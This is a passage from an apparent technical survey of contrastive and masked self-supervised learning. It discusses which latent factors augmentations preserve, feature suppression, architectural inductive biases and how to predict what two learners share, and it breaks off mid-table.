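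In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how much information about rotation is lost when rotation is added to the pipeline. They trained MoCo, another contrastive method, on 100 ImageNet classes with and without rotation, then tested whether a linear classifier could tell which of four angles an image had been turned to. Adding rotation lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3%, where guessing gives 25%. It also lowered object recognition accuracy slightly, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

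They also ran a version in which both views of a pair always had the same rotation. Orientation then never differs within a pair, so the third step of the procedure classifies it as content. But the rotation score recovered only to 45.5%, and object recognition fell further, to 78.1%. This is another example, now with photographs, of a factor that stays fixed but is poorly learned. However, a linear classifier could have missed information stored in a more complicated form.

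As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues proposed leave-one-out contrastive learning, which gives the encoder several output spaces. One space is invariant to every designated edit, and each of the others is invariant to all but one. To train the rotation-sensitive space, for example, they pair views with the same rotation but different colours, and use differently rotated views of the same image as negatives. The encoder then has to represent rotation to tell the positive from these negatives. With this method, the rotation score was 65.2%, higher than when training included no rotation, and object recognition stayed at 80.2%.

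Whether an invariance helps depends on the task. Leave-one-out training with rotation was more accurate than plain MoCo on photographs from unusual viewpoints (34.2% against 29.2%), but less accurate on corrupted images (42.7% against 48.2%). Training with randomised textures instead of rotation raised accuracy on the corrupted images to 51.3%.

### Later work on edits and factors

Theory still has no good way to translate pixel edits into changes in latent factors. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) model augmentations as equal random variation in every latent direction, and Rusak and colleagues (2024) extend this to allow different strengths. According to Reizinger and colleagues, neither model captures heavy cropping. Reizinger and colleagues also leave open how much designers need to know about the factors, since Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) claim that good augmentation requires no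 such prior knowledge.

Other researchers avoid the translation by controlling the factors more directly. In the settings it studies, *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) reports better representations from pairs of images that differ in their underlying factors than from pairs of edited copies. Its method, AdaSSL, also identified the factors of 3DIdent, the forerunner of Causal3DIdent, better than all the methods it was compared with. *Variance Fingerprints* still uses edited views but targets each edit at a known factor of simple drawn shapes, which made individual outputs correspond more closely to individual factors.

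## Predicting what two learners will share

Given the content factors of two view schemes, the block-identifiability theorem predicts how the resulting representations relate. Let $C_1$ be the set of content factors for the first learner and $C_2$ the set for the second, and write $c_{C_1}$ and $c_{C_2}$ for the values of those factors in an image $x$. If both learners meet the theorem's conditions and recover their content in full, then

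$$g_1(x) = h_1(c_{C_1}), \qquad g_2(x) = h_2(c_{C_2}),$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are invertible functions.

### Equal and overlapping content

If the two sets are equal, undoing $h_1$ gives the content, and applying $h_2$ to the content gives the second representation:

$$g_2(x) = h_2\big(h_1^{-1}(g_1(x))\big).$$

Each representation is then a function of the other, so neither model has information that the other lacks. But this function can be any invertible function, so a linear map between the two models may fit badly.

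If the sets only partly overlap, both learners still encode the factors in the overlap. The colour learner keeps shape and position, and the crop learner keeps shape and hue. Someone who knew $h_1$ and $h_2$ could compute shape from either representation, but shape need not be a separate coordinate in either. For example, the colour learner might output shape plus position and shape minus position, while the crop learner outputs shape plus hue and shape minus hue. Averaging either learner's two outputs then gives shape, although no single output equals it.

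In practice, nobody knows $h_1$ or $h_2$, but a theorem in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, by Yao, Xu and colleagues, offers a way to find the overlap without them. In their framework, each view depends on only some of the latent factors, and the content of a group of views is the set of factors that influence all of them. They prove that training one encoder per view for alignment and maximum entropy recovers this content as a block. They show that the overlap of two recovered blocks can also be recovered.

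One way to find what two learners share is to treat their representations as new views. The colour learner's representation depends on shape and position, and the crop learner's on shape and hue. We could run both learners on the same images and train a small network on top of each, making the two networks' outputs agree while keeping their entropy high. Both networks should then recover shape. In simulations with four views of six independent Gaussian factors, Yao and colleagues could predict the shared factors from the representations with $R^2$ close to 1, and the other factors with $R^2$ close to 0.

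The overlap does not have to be independent of the other factors, but isolating what only one learner keeps takes stronger assumptions. Yao and colleagues require position to be independent of shape before they can separate it from the colour learner's representation. To recover shape, position and hue as one block, they require all three to be mutually independent. Their proof also infers invertibility from uniform outputs, so the winding map of Cai and colleagues could be a problem whenever the overlap contains two or more factors.

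The rendered images of von Kügelgen and colleagues allow a rough check of the prediction. The encoder trained on direct changes of hue and the one trained on direct changes of position both recovered the kind of object, and they differed on spotlight position and background hue, as predicted. Both should also have recovered the object's rotation, but neither seems to have learned much more about it than can be inferred from the kind of object.

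### Whether full agreement requires equal content

Two models fully agree if each representation is an exact function of the other, which requires their content sets to be equal. For example, if hue is content for the crop learner but not for the colour learner, an exact translation from the colour learner's representation to the crop learner's would make hue a function of shape and position. The theorem's density condition rules this out. If the factors are also independent, the colour learner's representation contains no information about hue, so a translation could not recover hue even approximately.

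The two learners' augmentations can differ as long as their content sets match. One pipeline might shift hue slightly in every pair, and another might replace it completely in one pair out of ten. If both leave only shape and position fixed, the theorem predicts that their optimal encoders are functions of each other.

For weaker kinds of agreement, the "only if" claim fails. Three worked examples show how, using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. The calculation is simple for whitened representations, whose outputs are uncorrelated with each other and have variance 1. If the first model has outputs $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ and the second $b_1, \ldots, b_n$, then

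$$\text{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}} \sum_{i,j} \operatorname{corr}(a_i, b_j)^2.$$

| First learner keeps | Second learner keeps | Factors in common | Exact translation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and position | Shape and hue | Shape | For shape only | 0.50 |
| A Gaussian factor | Another Gaussian factor, correlated with the first at 0.9 | None | No | 0.81 |
| A Gaussian factor, as $z$ | The same factor, as $z + z^3$ | All | Yes | 0.73 |

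If one learner outputs shape and position directly, the other outputs shape and hue, and all three factors are independent, the only non-zero correlation between their outputs is that of shape with itself, which is 1. The score is therefore $1/\sqrt{2 \times 2} = 0.5$, and rotating either representation would not change it. More generally, for whitened, independent factors and linear encodings, the score is the number of shared factors divided by $\sqrt{|C_1||C_2|}$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the sets of factors the two learners encode.

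Two learners can also encode different factors that are correlated, here at 0.9. Each learner has a single output, so their CKA is the squared correlation, $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Either factor can change while the other stays fixed. The learners share no factor, but they score higher than the pair that shares shape. With a correlation of 0.99, the score would be 0.98.

Suppose one learner represents a factor as $z$ and the other represents it as $z + z^3$. The function $z + z^3$ always increases with $z$, so it is invertible and the two learners hold exactly the same information. If $z$ is a standard Gaussian, the averages of $z^2$, $z^4$ and $z^6$ are 1, 3 and 15, so the covariance of $z$ with $z + z^3$ is $1 + 3 = 4$ and the variance of $z + z^3$ is $1 + 2 \times 3 + 15 = 22$. The squared correlation is $4^2/22 \approx 0.73$, lower than for the pair with no factor in common.

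A nonlinear regression from one model to the other would rank the last two pairs correctly. Its $R^2$ could reach 1 for the same factor on two scales, but no more than 0.81 for the correlated factors. A score of 0.81 still would not show that the models represent different factors, because both could represent the same factor noisily.

### Suppressed factors

The prediction of full agreement also assumes that each learner recovers all of its content. Contrastive learners often recover only part of it, a failure known as feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets in which an easy feature and a harder one compete, and both stay fixed across views. In one dataset, they stamped a handwritten digit onto each ImageNet photograph in nine places before making the views. As they increased the number of distinct digits, the representation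 became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the photographed objects. A network trained with object labels lost almost no accuracy.

Each image in another dataset had two digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranged from 20 to 80. SimCLR was trained on these images at two temperatures, using crops as the augmentation. A linear classifier was then tested on how well it could recognise the fixed-size digit from the representation.

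| Accuracy on the small digit (%) | Other digit 20 wide | 50 wide | 60 wide | 80 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Trained with labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

Crops that miss the small digit cannot explain the fall, because that digit stayed the same size throughout and the encoders learned it well when the other digit was also small. When the larger digit was 60 pixels wide, the two SimCLR encoders differed greatly in how much information they kept about the small digit, even though they had the same data, views and architecture. Someone comparing their view schemes would have predicted full agreement.

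The spread term of the loss helps explain this, because a few easy features can be enough to tell images apart. Chen, Luo and Li added channels of random bits to images and did not augment these channels, so both views had the same bits. A few bits were enough to stop the encoder from learning useful features of handwritten digits. Ten bits can label 1,024 images, which is as many as a large batch contains. Once the encoder can distinguish the images in a batch by their bits, it gains little by representing anything else. Larger batches are not a practical remedy, because each extra bit doubles the number of images that the bits can label. A variational autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the image, was affected much less.

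*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proved that an encoder can suppress a feature even at the lowest possible loss. The paper defines a feature as suppressed if the encoder's representations have the same distribution for every value of that feature. The proof assumes that the features are independent and that each is uniformly distributed on a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. For any one feature, there is then an optimal encoder that suppresses it and another that keeps it, because an encoder that outputs a single feature already aligns all pairs and fills the sphere evenly. Two learners with identical views could therefore both reach the optimum but share nothing, if one represented only the first feature and the other only the second.

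This is consistent with the block-identifiability theorem, which assumes that the encoder has as many outputs as there are content factors. In the construction of Robinson and colleagues, the output can represent only one of several features. A designer who does not know the number of content factors cannot rule out having too few outputs to represent them all.

Robinson and colleagues also showed that training settings affect which features an encoder keeps. Their images varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. With a high temperature or easy negatives, encoders represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. With a low temperature or hard negatives, the pattern reversed. Across 33 encoders, a lower loss went with fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. To counter this, they perturbed the representations during training to hide the features the encoder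 was already using. This reduced feature suppression but did not guarantee that the encoder would recover every feature.

Suppression is still an active research problem. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) addresses it in models trained on one data type and in models trained on several, such as CLIP, which learns from images and captions. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), a study of leukaemia diagnosis, defines suppression as the failure to recover at least one feature from a chosen list exactly from the representation. This definition is more useful for comparing two learners than one that requires a feature to be lost completely, because a factor that one model keeps only partly also limits how well the models agree.

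### Architecture and the choice among solutions

If many encoders reach a similar loss, the architecture and training algorithm help determine which one training finds. These influences, which don't come from the data, are called inductive biases. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) demonstrated their effect with an artificial example in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s. The first few values determine a label, and the augmentation multiplies all the later ones by a random number between 0 and 1.

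| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, good | 4.939 | 100 |
| Constructed, bad | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5 |

Both constructed encoders reach the lowest possible loss, but with one of them a linear classifier predicts the label no better than chance. The linear encoder has the highest loss in the table and almost perfect accuracy. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised the two-layer network's accuracy by 15 points with almost no change in loss.

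The augmentation was meant to make the later values irrelevant, but it never changes their signs. Those signs therefore count as content under the block-identifiability theorem, and an encoder with limited outputs can use them instead of the values that determine the label. Saunshi and colleagues call such augmentations disjoint because no view could have come from two different inputs, which means that the identity of the original input is also fixed across views.

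If no two inputs can produce the same augmented view, and the representation has far fewer dimensions than there are inputs, then any encoder provably has a counterpart that achieves an equal or lower loss but is nearly useless for linear classification. Shuffling which input gets which representation produces this counterpart, and a linear classifier trained on the shuffled representations can do little better than guess. The block-identifiability theorem rules out arbitrary shuffles of this kind by assuming continuous factors and smooth encoders, so it too depends on an assumption about the encoder.

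Standard augmentations seem to produce nearly disjoint sets of views from different images. Saunshi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to identify which of 5,000 images of the same class an augmented view came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on new views.

Their most direct test of architecture added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image, enough to identify it in every view. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-18), a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer with the same loss and the same views. The transformer and the Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy at recognising objects was close to chance. The ResNet ignored the pixels and recognised objects well. Both the pixels and the objects were available to all three networks in both views, but their architectures led them to learn different things.

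Consistent with this result, *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) shows that a contrastive model of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. Two models with different architectures could therefore recover different parts of the same content.

Architecture can also preserve factors that the views vary. *The Loss Is Not Enough* concerns a stronger kind of recovery than block-identifiability, in which the representation equals the latent space up to a rotation or reflection and so preserves all its distances. This recovery requires the view scheme to satisfy a diversity condition: from almost any starting point, the second view can land in every region of the latent space that the data occupy. A scheme that keeps any factor fixed as content violates the condition, because the second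 view can never have a different value for that factor.

Without diversity, a distorted representation can have a lower loss than a faithful one. The proof splits the latent vector into a fixed part $u$ and a varying part $v$, and considers the map

$$h_\lambda(u, v) = \frac{(u, \lambda v)}{\lVert (u, \lambda v) \rVert},$$

with $\lambda$ slightly below 1. Shrinking $v$ brings positive pairs closer together, and for a small enough change this gain outweighs the cost in spread. The block-identifiability theorem describes the same pressure when it predicts that an encoder will discard style.

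The accompanying experiments used five processes to generate observations from points on a sphere in three dimensions. When the views varied every coordinate, a general-purpose network recovered the latent space almost perfectly, with a linear $R^2$ of at least 0.99. When the first coordinate was fixed, the score fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the processes, and to 0.72 for the fifth, with large differences between runs. An encoder that kept the fixed coordinate in linear form and discarded the other two would have scored about 0.33, so the lower-scoring networks must have lost some information about the fixed coordinate or stored it in a nonlinear form.

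For four of the processes, the experiments also included an encoder designed to invert the process. With the first coordinate still fixed, these encoders scored between 0.88 and 1.00, so they kept the varying coordinates too. A prediction based only on the view scheme would have classed those coordinates as style and left them out. Designing such an encoder requires knowing how the data arose, which is rarely possible for photographs, but the results show that the architecture can also make a learner keep factors that the view scheme alone would predict it discards.

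With ordinary images, richer augmentation seems to reduce the influence of architecture. Saunshi and colleagues found that their three architectures behaved similarly under the full SimCLR pipeline but diverged without crops and flips. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, a ResNet outperformed a transformer, which outperformed a plain network with no built-in assumptions about images. Removing crops considerably widened the gap between the ResNet and the plain network. Predictions based on view schemes are therefore probably more reliable when both learners use rich augmentation and similar architectures. However, these comparisons measured object recognition, and two encoders can recognise objects equally well while differing in the other factors they keep.

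## Allowing for information that augmentation fails to remove

Feature suppression makes learners lose factors that their views hold fixed, but encoders also sometimes keep factors that their views change. If the colour learner still represents hue, it shares more with the crop learner than their content sets predict. The correction depends on whether the encoder responds to the style factor itself or only to content that predicts it.

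### Style that content predicts

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated data, which they made more complicated in stages. A three-layer network with random weights mixed five content factors and five style factors into observations. They trained a five-output encoder with InfoNCE, then used nonlinear regression to predict both groups of factors from its representation.

| Chance that a style factor changes in a pair | Dependence among factors | $R^2$ for content | $R^2$ for style |
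|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | none | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | none | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | as above, and style depends on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Changing style less often made almost no difference, which fits the definition of style as anything that can change. Dependence had a large effect, for two reasons.

In the last row, each style factor is a weighted sum of the content factors plus noise. The published settings imply that the content part has a variance of about 25 on average and the noise about 5, so content alone would predict a typical style factor with an $R^2$ of roughly $25/30 \approx 0.8$. An encoder that recovered the content perfectly and ignored everything else would get about the score in the table. The score is therefore compatible with the theorem, as with species and fur colour.

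The score of 0.37 in the third row needs another explanation, because content and style are independent there. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute it to spare capacity in the encoder. The five content factors are correlated, so fewer than five dimensions can hold most of their information, and an encoder with only three outputs recovered them almost completely. With five outputs, the encoder had room for some style.

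In theory, it should still have used that room for the small remaining variation in content. But the theorem describes the exact minimum of an idealised loss, whereas the simulation estimated entropy from batches of 6,144 examples. The changes to the style factors were also correlated in this row, so some combinations of those factors may have barely differed between views.

Comparing a probe's score with what content alone would achieve can separate the two explanations. A more direct test is to change only the style of an input and see whether the representation moves. Recolouring an animal should shift its representation if the encoder has kept colour itself, but not if fur colour is only being inferred from species.

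### Factors that change by different amounts

The block-identifiability theorem does not apply when augmentation changes every latent factor, but many augmentations change every factor at least a little and some factors a lot.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, analysed a case of this kind. The latent vector $z$ lies on a sphere, with all positions equally likely. The latent vector $\tilde{z}$ of the second view follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere:

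$$p(\tilde{z} \mid z) \propto e^{\kappa\, z \cdot \tilde{z}}.$$

A larger $\kappa$ keeps the two views closer together, but every direction still varies between them, and by the same amount. In this setting, an encoder that minimises InfoNCE with unlimited negatives provably recovers all of $z$, up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale.

In the proof, minimizing InfoNCE with unlimited negatives makes the distribution of partners implied by the encoder's dot products match the true one. The encoder must therefore preserve the dot product of every two latent vectors up to a constant factor, and on a sphere only rotations and reflections do that.

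In Zimmermann and colleagues' simulations with ten latent dimensions, a linear regression recovered the latent vector from the representation with an $R^2$ of 99.4% when all the assumptions held. The score stayed between 98.1% and 99.9% with other distributions or latent spaces. Regression on the raw observations gave only 62% to 68%.

Recovery was also high when the factors changed a great deal between views. For $\kappa = 1$ in ten dimensions, the formula implies a correlation of only about 0.1 between the values of one coordinate in the two views, and for $\kappa = 10$ it implies about 0.63. Recovery was above 99% in both cases. A factor that changes a great deal can still help to identify the true partner, as long as the encoder has an output for it and the loss treats it like the others. But recovery collapsed when the data were more concentrated than the positive pairs, because positives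 then looked no more alike than negatives.

Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, removed the assumption of equal change. In their model,

$$p(\tilde{z} \mid z) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i (\tilde{z}_i - z_i)^2\Big),$$

where a large $\lambda_i$ means that factor $i$ changes little between views. Content is then the extreme case of a very large $\lambda_i$. They simulated ten factors, of which five varied more than the other five. Ordinary InfoNCE lost the more variable factors, with $R^2$ near 0, even though the encoder had ten outputs. In the setting that they examined most closely, the values of $\lambda$ were 5 and 25. By a rough calculation, these correspond to correlations of about 0.7 and 0.9 between views. A factor can therefore disappear while it is still strongly correlated across views, if other factors are more stable.

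InfoNCE penalizes a mismatch equally in every output, so an encoder can reduce the penalty from a factor that varies between views by representing it at a smaller scale. Rusak and colleagues proposed AnInfoNCE, which learns a separate weight for each output, and proved that it recovers all the factors up to rotations and reflections among those that vary equally. On images of handwritten digits generated from ten factors, each with a different degree of variability, AnInfoNCE recovered the factors with an average $R^2$ of 99.7%, compared with 77.4% for InfoNCE. Both losses were used with the same views, so the view scheme alone did not determine how much style information the encoder kept.

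A shortage of outputs also favours the more stable factors. Suppose that every latent factor is an independent Gaussian variable with variance 1, and that its values in the two views have correlation $\rho$. Once the first value is known, the variance of the second falls from 1 to $1 - \rho^2$. The mutual information between the values, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is

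$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2} \ln(1 - \rho^2).$$

If a view scheme leaves position with a correlation of 0.9 between views and hue with 0.3, position contributes 0.83 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and hue only 0.05. A learner with a single linear output would do best to represent position alone, because an equal mixture of the two factors would have a correlation of 0.6 and contribute just 0.22 nats. With a second output, the learner could add hue, but it would gain little.

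In this example, neither factor is content by the strict definition, yet a learner with one output would keep position in full and drop hue. The ranking is only a guide to what a learner keeps in real training. InfoNCE maximises a lower bound on mutual information, and Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a tighter bound can produce worse representations. Real augmentations are also less regular than Gaussian noise. When Rusak and colleagues mapped augmented digits into a latent space, the distribution of differences within positive pairs sometimes had two peaks, which a single correlation describes poorly.

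If a factor survives because augmentation changes it only weakly, stronger augmentation should remove more of it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, observed this with photographs. They trained SimSiam on STL-10 with increasingly strong colour jitter and estimated how much information the representation contained about each image's colour histogram. This information fell as the jitter became stronger, and so did accuracy on flower and food recognition, which depend on colour. Two laboratories that both list "colour jitter" in their pipelines could therefore train encoders that keep quite different amounts of colour information.

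### Style below the projector

Many self-supervised methods train an encoder $g$ with a projector $q$, a small network on top of the encoder that engineers usually discard after training. The loss applies to $q(g(x))$, so the theorems describe the projector's output, while people mostly use and compare the encoder's output, $g(x)$.

The difference matters because the projector can remove style by itself. If $g(x)$ contains hue and $q$ discards it, the positive pairs still match perfectly and the loss does not change. The projector cannot create information about the image, so the encoder's output contains everything in the projector's output and may contain more.

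Rusak and colleagues measured this by training linear classifiers to detect colour edits to an image, such as changes in brightness or hue. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows average accuracy over five kinds of edit, with accuracy at recognising objects for comparison.

| Dataset and loss | Edits, from encoder (%) | Edits, after projector (%) | Objects, from encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
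| CIFAR-10, InfoNCE | 57.7 | 51.8 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE | 80.5 | 69.0 | 88.4 |
| ImageNet, InfoNCE | 74.4 | 53.0 | 68.2 |
| ImageNet, AnInfoNCE | 79.3 | 57.1 | 59.0 |

Training with InfoNCE on ImageNet made the projector's output nearly invariant to augmentations, but the encoder's output still varied with them. A linear classifier could tell whether an image had been turned grey with 98.7% accuracy from the encoder's output and 58.6% from the projector's. AnInfoNCE kept more style information at both layers but did worse at recognising objects. However, detecting an edit is only a proxy for style, because a classifier may detect that a picture is unnaturally bright even if the encoder doesn't represent the hue of any particular object.

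Von Kügelgen and colleagues came to a different conclusion using rendered images and a network with eight output units and 100 units in the layer below. They argued that the lower layer is useful because it preserves content that the output loses, and that its scores for style are not much higher. This holds for the object's hue under colour distortion, which scored 0.10 at the output and 0.13 in the lower layer. But when the views differed directly in position, the score for the object's third position coordinate rose from 0.01 at the output to 0.75 in the lower layer, a clear exception. This coordinate does not depend on any other factor in the dataset, so the lower layer must have kept it as style. Under small crops with colour distortion, the score for background hue also rose, from 0.02 to 0.58. The lower layer seems to preserve both content and style, in proportions that depend on the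 views.

Theory does not yet predict how much style remains in the encoder. Reizinger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that identifiability theory does not explain why discarding the projector helps or why models fail to learn some latent information, a problem called dimensional collapse that Jing and colleagues described in 2022. Reizinger and colleagues add that these problems suggest the Platonic representation hypothesis can hold only for some models.

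Researchers comparing two models should state which layers they use. If the colour learner's encoder keeps hue but its projector removes it, comparing the two encoders would show that the colour learner shares hue with the crop learner, while comparing their trained outputs would not. Running the same probe before and after the projector shows whether the projector removes hue.

### Style that designers keep on purpose

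Invariance to colour or position is a disadvantage for tasks that depend on them, so some methods add a reason to retain style. Lee and colleagues' method, AugSelf, keeps the usual loss and adds a second one. A small extra network receives the encoder's representations of both views and predicts how their augmentation settings differed, for example how far apart the crops were or how much brighter one view was. The total loss is

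$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimSiam}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{AugSelf}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second task. The encoder has to record the colours of each view for the extra network to estimate the difference, while the projector can still discard them for the original loss.

AugSelf improved transfer to other datasets in 20 of 22 tests with SimSiam and MoCo. For SimSiam trained on STL-10, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 72.2% on flowers, but only from 82.4% to 82.8% on CIFAR-10. This suggests that much of the benefit came from restored colour information. Classing colour as style from the augmentation list alone would lead to the wrong prediction that such an encoder discards it.

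AugSelf stores style and content in one shared representation. Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, put them in separate spaces instead. With colour distortion and rotation, for instance, their method has one content space and two style spaces, each with its own projector on a common encoder. It makes three kinds of positive pair:

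- pairs that differ in both colour distortion and rotation, which train the content space;
- pairs with the same colour distortion but different rotations, which train the colour space;
- pairs with the same rotation but different colour distortions, which train the rotation space.

Matching pairs in this way does not guarantee that the spaces separate, because content is the same in all three kinds of pair and every space could store a copy of it. Eastwood and colleagues therefore maximise the joint entropy of all the spaces, which penalises redundant copies. They also maximise the entropy of the content space alone, because otherwise the content could be spread across all three spaces. The leave-one-out method of Xiao and colleagues also uses several spaces but does not separate content from style.

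Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, their approach identifies the content as a block and each style component individually. One assumption is that each augmentation changes its own style component independently of the others. Real augmentations may violate this, for example when rotating an image also moves the object across the frame. When the separation works, it makes two models easier to compare, because one can match their content spaces without interference from retained colour or orientation.

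### Predictions when invariance is partial

When invariance is partial, a factor's status as content or style no longer settles whether two learners share it. It also matters how much of the factor each learner retains, and how prominently. The running example shows why these need separate attention. Let the crop learner output shape and hue, and let the colour learner output shape, position and perhaps a trace of hue. All the factors are independent, and every output has variance 1 except the colour learner's hue. For outputs that each represent one factor, linear CKA is

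$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}},$$

where $v_i$ and $w_i$ are the variances that the two learners give to factor $i$.

| Hue in the colour learner | Crop learner's representation computable from the colour learner's? | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | 0.500 |
| Present at a tenth of the normal amplitude | Yes | 0.505 |
| Present at full amplitude | Yes | 0.816 |

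A faint but noiseless trace of hue hardly changes CKA, yet it allows the colour learner's outputs to be translated exactly into the crop learner's. The reverse translation remains impossible because the crop learner lacks position. Whitening the colour learner's outputs, which gives them all variance 1, would raise CKA from 0.505 to 0.816 without adding any information. A low CKA is therefore poor evidence that augmentation removed a factor.

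In practice, the trace left after augmentation would be noisy. If hue were recoverable with an $R^2$ of 0.3 from the colour learner and 0.9 from the crop learner, and their errors were independent, the $R^2$ between their estimates of hue would be about $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$. We can use such products to forecast sharing for the style factors that survive augmentation, reserving values near 1 for content that both learners recover.

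Style information that survives augmentation also affects the choice between the two explanations of convergence. Two learners with different view schemes may agree more than their content sets allow because neither scheme fully removed information about the factors it changed. One would need to check whether the agreement persists under stronger augmentations, or in the trained outputs, before treating it as evidence that the world determines a single representation.

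## Finding the invariances in masked prediction and joint-embedding prediction

The colour learner and the crop learner both depend on edits that a designer chose. Many self-supervised models learn without such edits, by predicting a hidden part of each input from the rest. To compare such a model with another learner, we have to work out what takes the place of content.

### The visible and hidden parts as two views

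The masked autoencoder (MAE) is the simplest case. One training step on an image goes as follows:

1. Cut the image into a grid of square patches.
2. Hide a random selection of them, commonly 75%.
3. Give the encoder $g$ the visible patches and their positions.
4. Give the encoder's output to a second network, the decoder $d$, which fills in the pixels of the hidden patches.
5. Adjust both networks to reduce the squared error in those pixels.

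The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert d(g(x_{\text{vis}})) - x_{\text{hid}} \rVert^2 .$$

The two views are the visible and hidden parts of the image. The view scheme's settings are the mask ratio (the share of the image that is hidden) and the patch size (the smallest unit the mask can hide).

A model gets the lowest squared error by predicting the average of all the hidden parts that could go with the visible part. The encoder therefore has to keep the factors that change this average, which are the counterpart of content. A factor doesn't have to be identical in the two parts, as long as the visible part helps to predict the hidden one. But the encoder has no reason to keep a factor that leaves the average unchanged. For example, if the stripes in a distant hidden region could start anywhere, their average is a flat grey, so knowing that the region is striped doesn't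 lower the error.

This loss does not penalise an encoder for keeping more information than it needs, because the decoder can ignore the surplus. We can therefore infer from a masking scheme which factors an encoder has to keep, but not which ones it will discard.

In the running example of drawn objects, suppose the mask leaves part of the object visible. The visible hue helps predict the hidden colours, and the visible outline helps predict which hidden patches contain the object, so shape, position and hue all act as content. A masked autoencoder should then share shape and position with the colour learner, and shape and hue with the crop learner, although the colour and crop learners share only shape with each other.

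### Masking as implicit alignment

In *How Mask Matters*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022) connect masked prediction to the alignment of positive pairs. Suppose two photographs of cars have different visible parts but the same hidden part, a tyre. The decoder has to produce the same tyre from both visible parts, so training pushes its outputs for them together. The two visible parts therefore act as a positive pair, although training never explicitly pairs them.

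Write $r(x) = d(g(x))$ for the decoder's output, scaled to length 1, and let $x_1$ and $x_1^+$ be two visible parts that share a hidden part. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} \ge -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_1)\cdot r(x_1^+)\big] - \varepsilon + \text{const},$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how badly the decoder, paired with a suitable encoder, would reproduce an input that it could see in full. A low reconstruction loss therefore requires good alignment, though good alignment does not ensure a low loss. Exact matches between hidden parts must be very rare in photographs, so the result is an idealisation.

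The bound applies to the decoder's output, and it extends to the encoder only if the decoder does not stretch or shrink distances too much. Zhang and colleagues compare the decoder to a projector, so here too it matters which layer one examines.

When Zhang and colleagues trained a masked autoencoder without masks on 100 ImageNet classes, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the encoder's output fell from 61.2% to 17.4%. They also showed that masked autoencoders avoid complete collapse without negative examples, because a constant encoder cannot reduce the loss below the variance of the hidden parts. The representations still became concentrated in fewer dimensions during training. Adding a loss term that spreads them out raised linear accuracy to 67.5% but barely changed accuracy after fine-tuning the whole network (86.9% without the term and 86.8% with it). A linear probe may therefore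 understate what a masked autoencoder has learned.

### How the mask selects a level of description

We cannot tell from alignment alone which factors a given mask favours. In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) address this with a model in which high-level factors generate lower-level ones, and the lowest-level factors generate pixels. New randomness enters at every level.

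For each mask, they prove that there is a unique smallest set of latent factors $c$ that contains all the information in the visible part that helps reconstruct the hidden part. Given the right number of dimensions, an optimal masked autoencoder recovers $c$ up to a one-to-one function. The proof assumes that each step of the generating process is invertible and that the networks lose no information. It also treats one of the decoder's inputs as random, whereas a real masked autoencoder has no random input there and can only predict averages.

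A small example shows how the mask selects $c$. An object has four parts, each covering four patches. A number $o$ stands for the object's identity. Part $k$ has the texture $t_k = o + e_k$, and each patch shows the texture of its part plus noise. The identity, the deviations $e_k$ and the noise are independent Gaussians with variance 1.

| Mask | Factor linking the visible and hidden patches | Best prediction of a hidden patch |
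|---|---|---|
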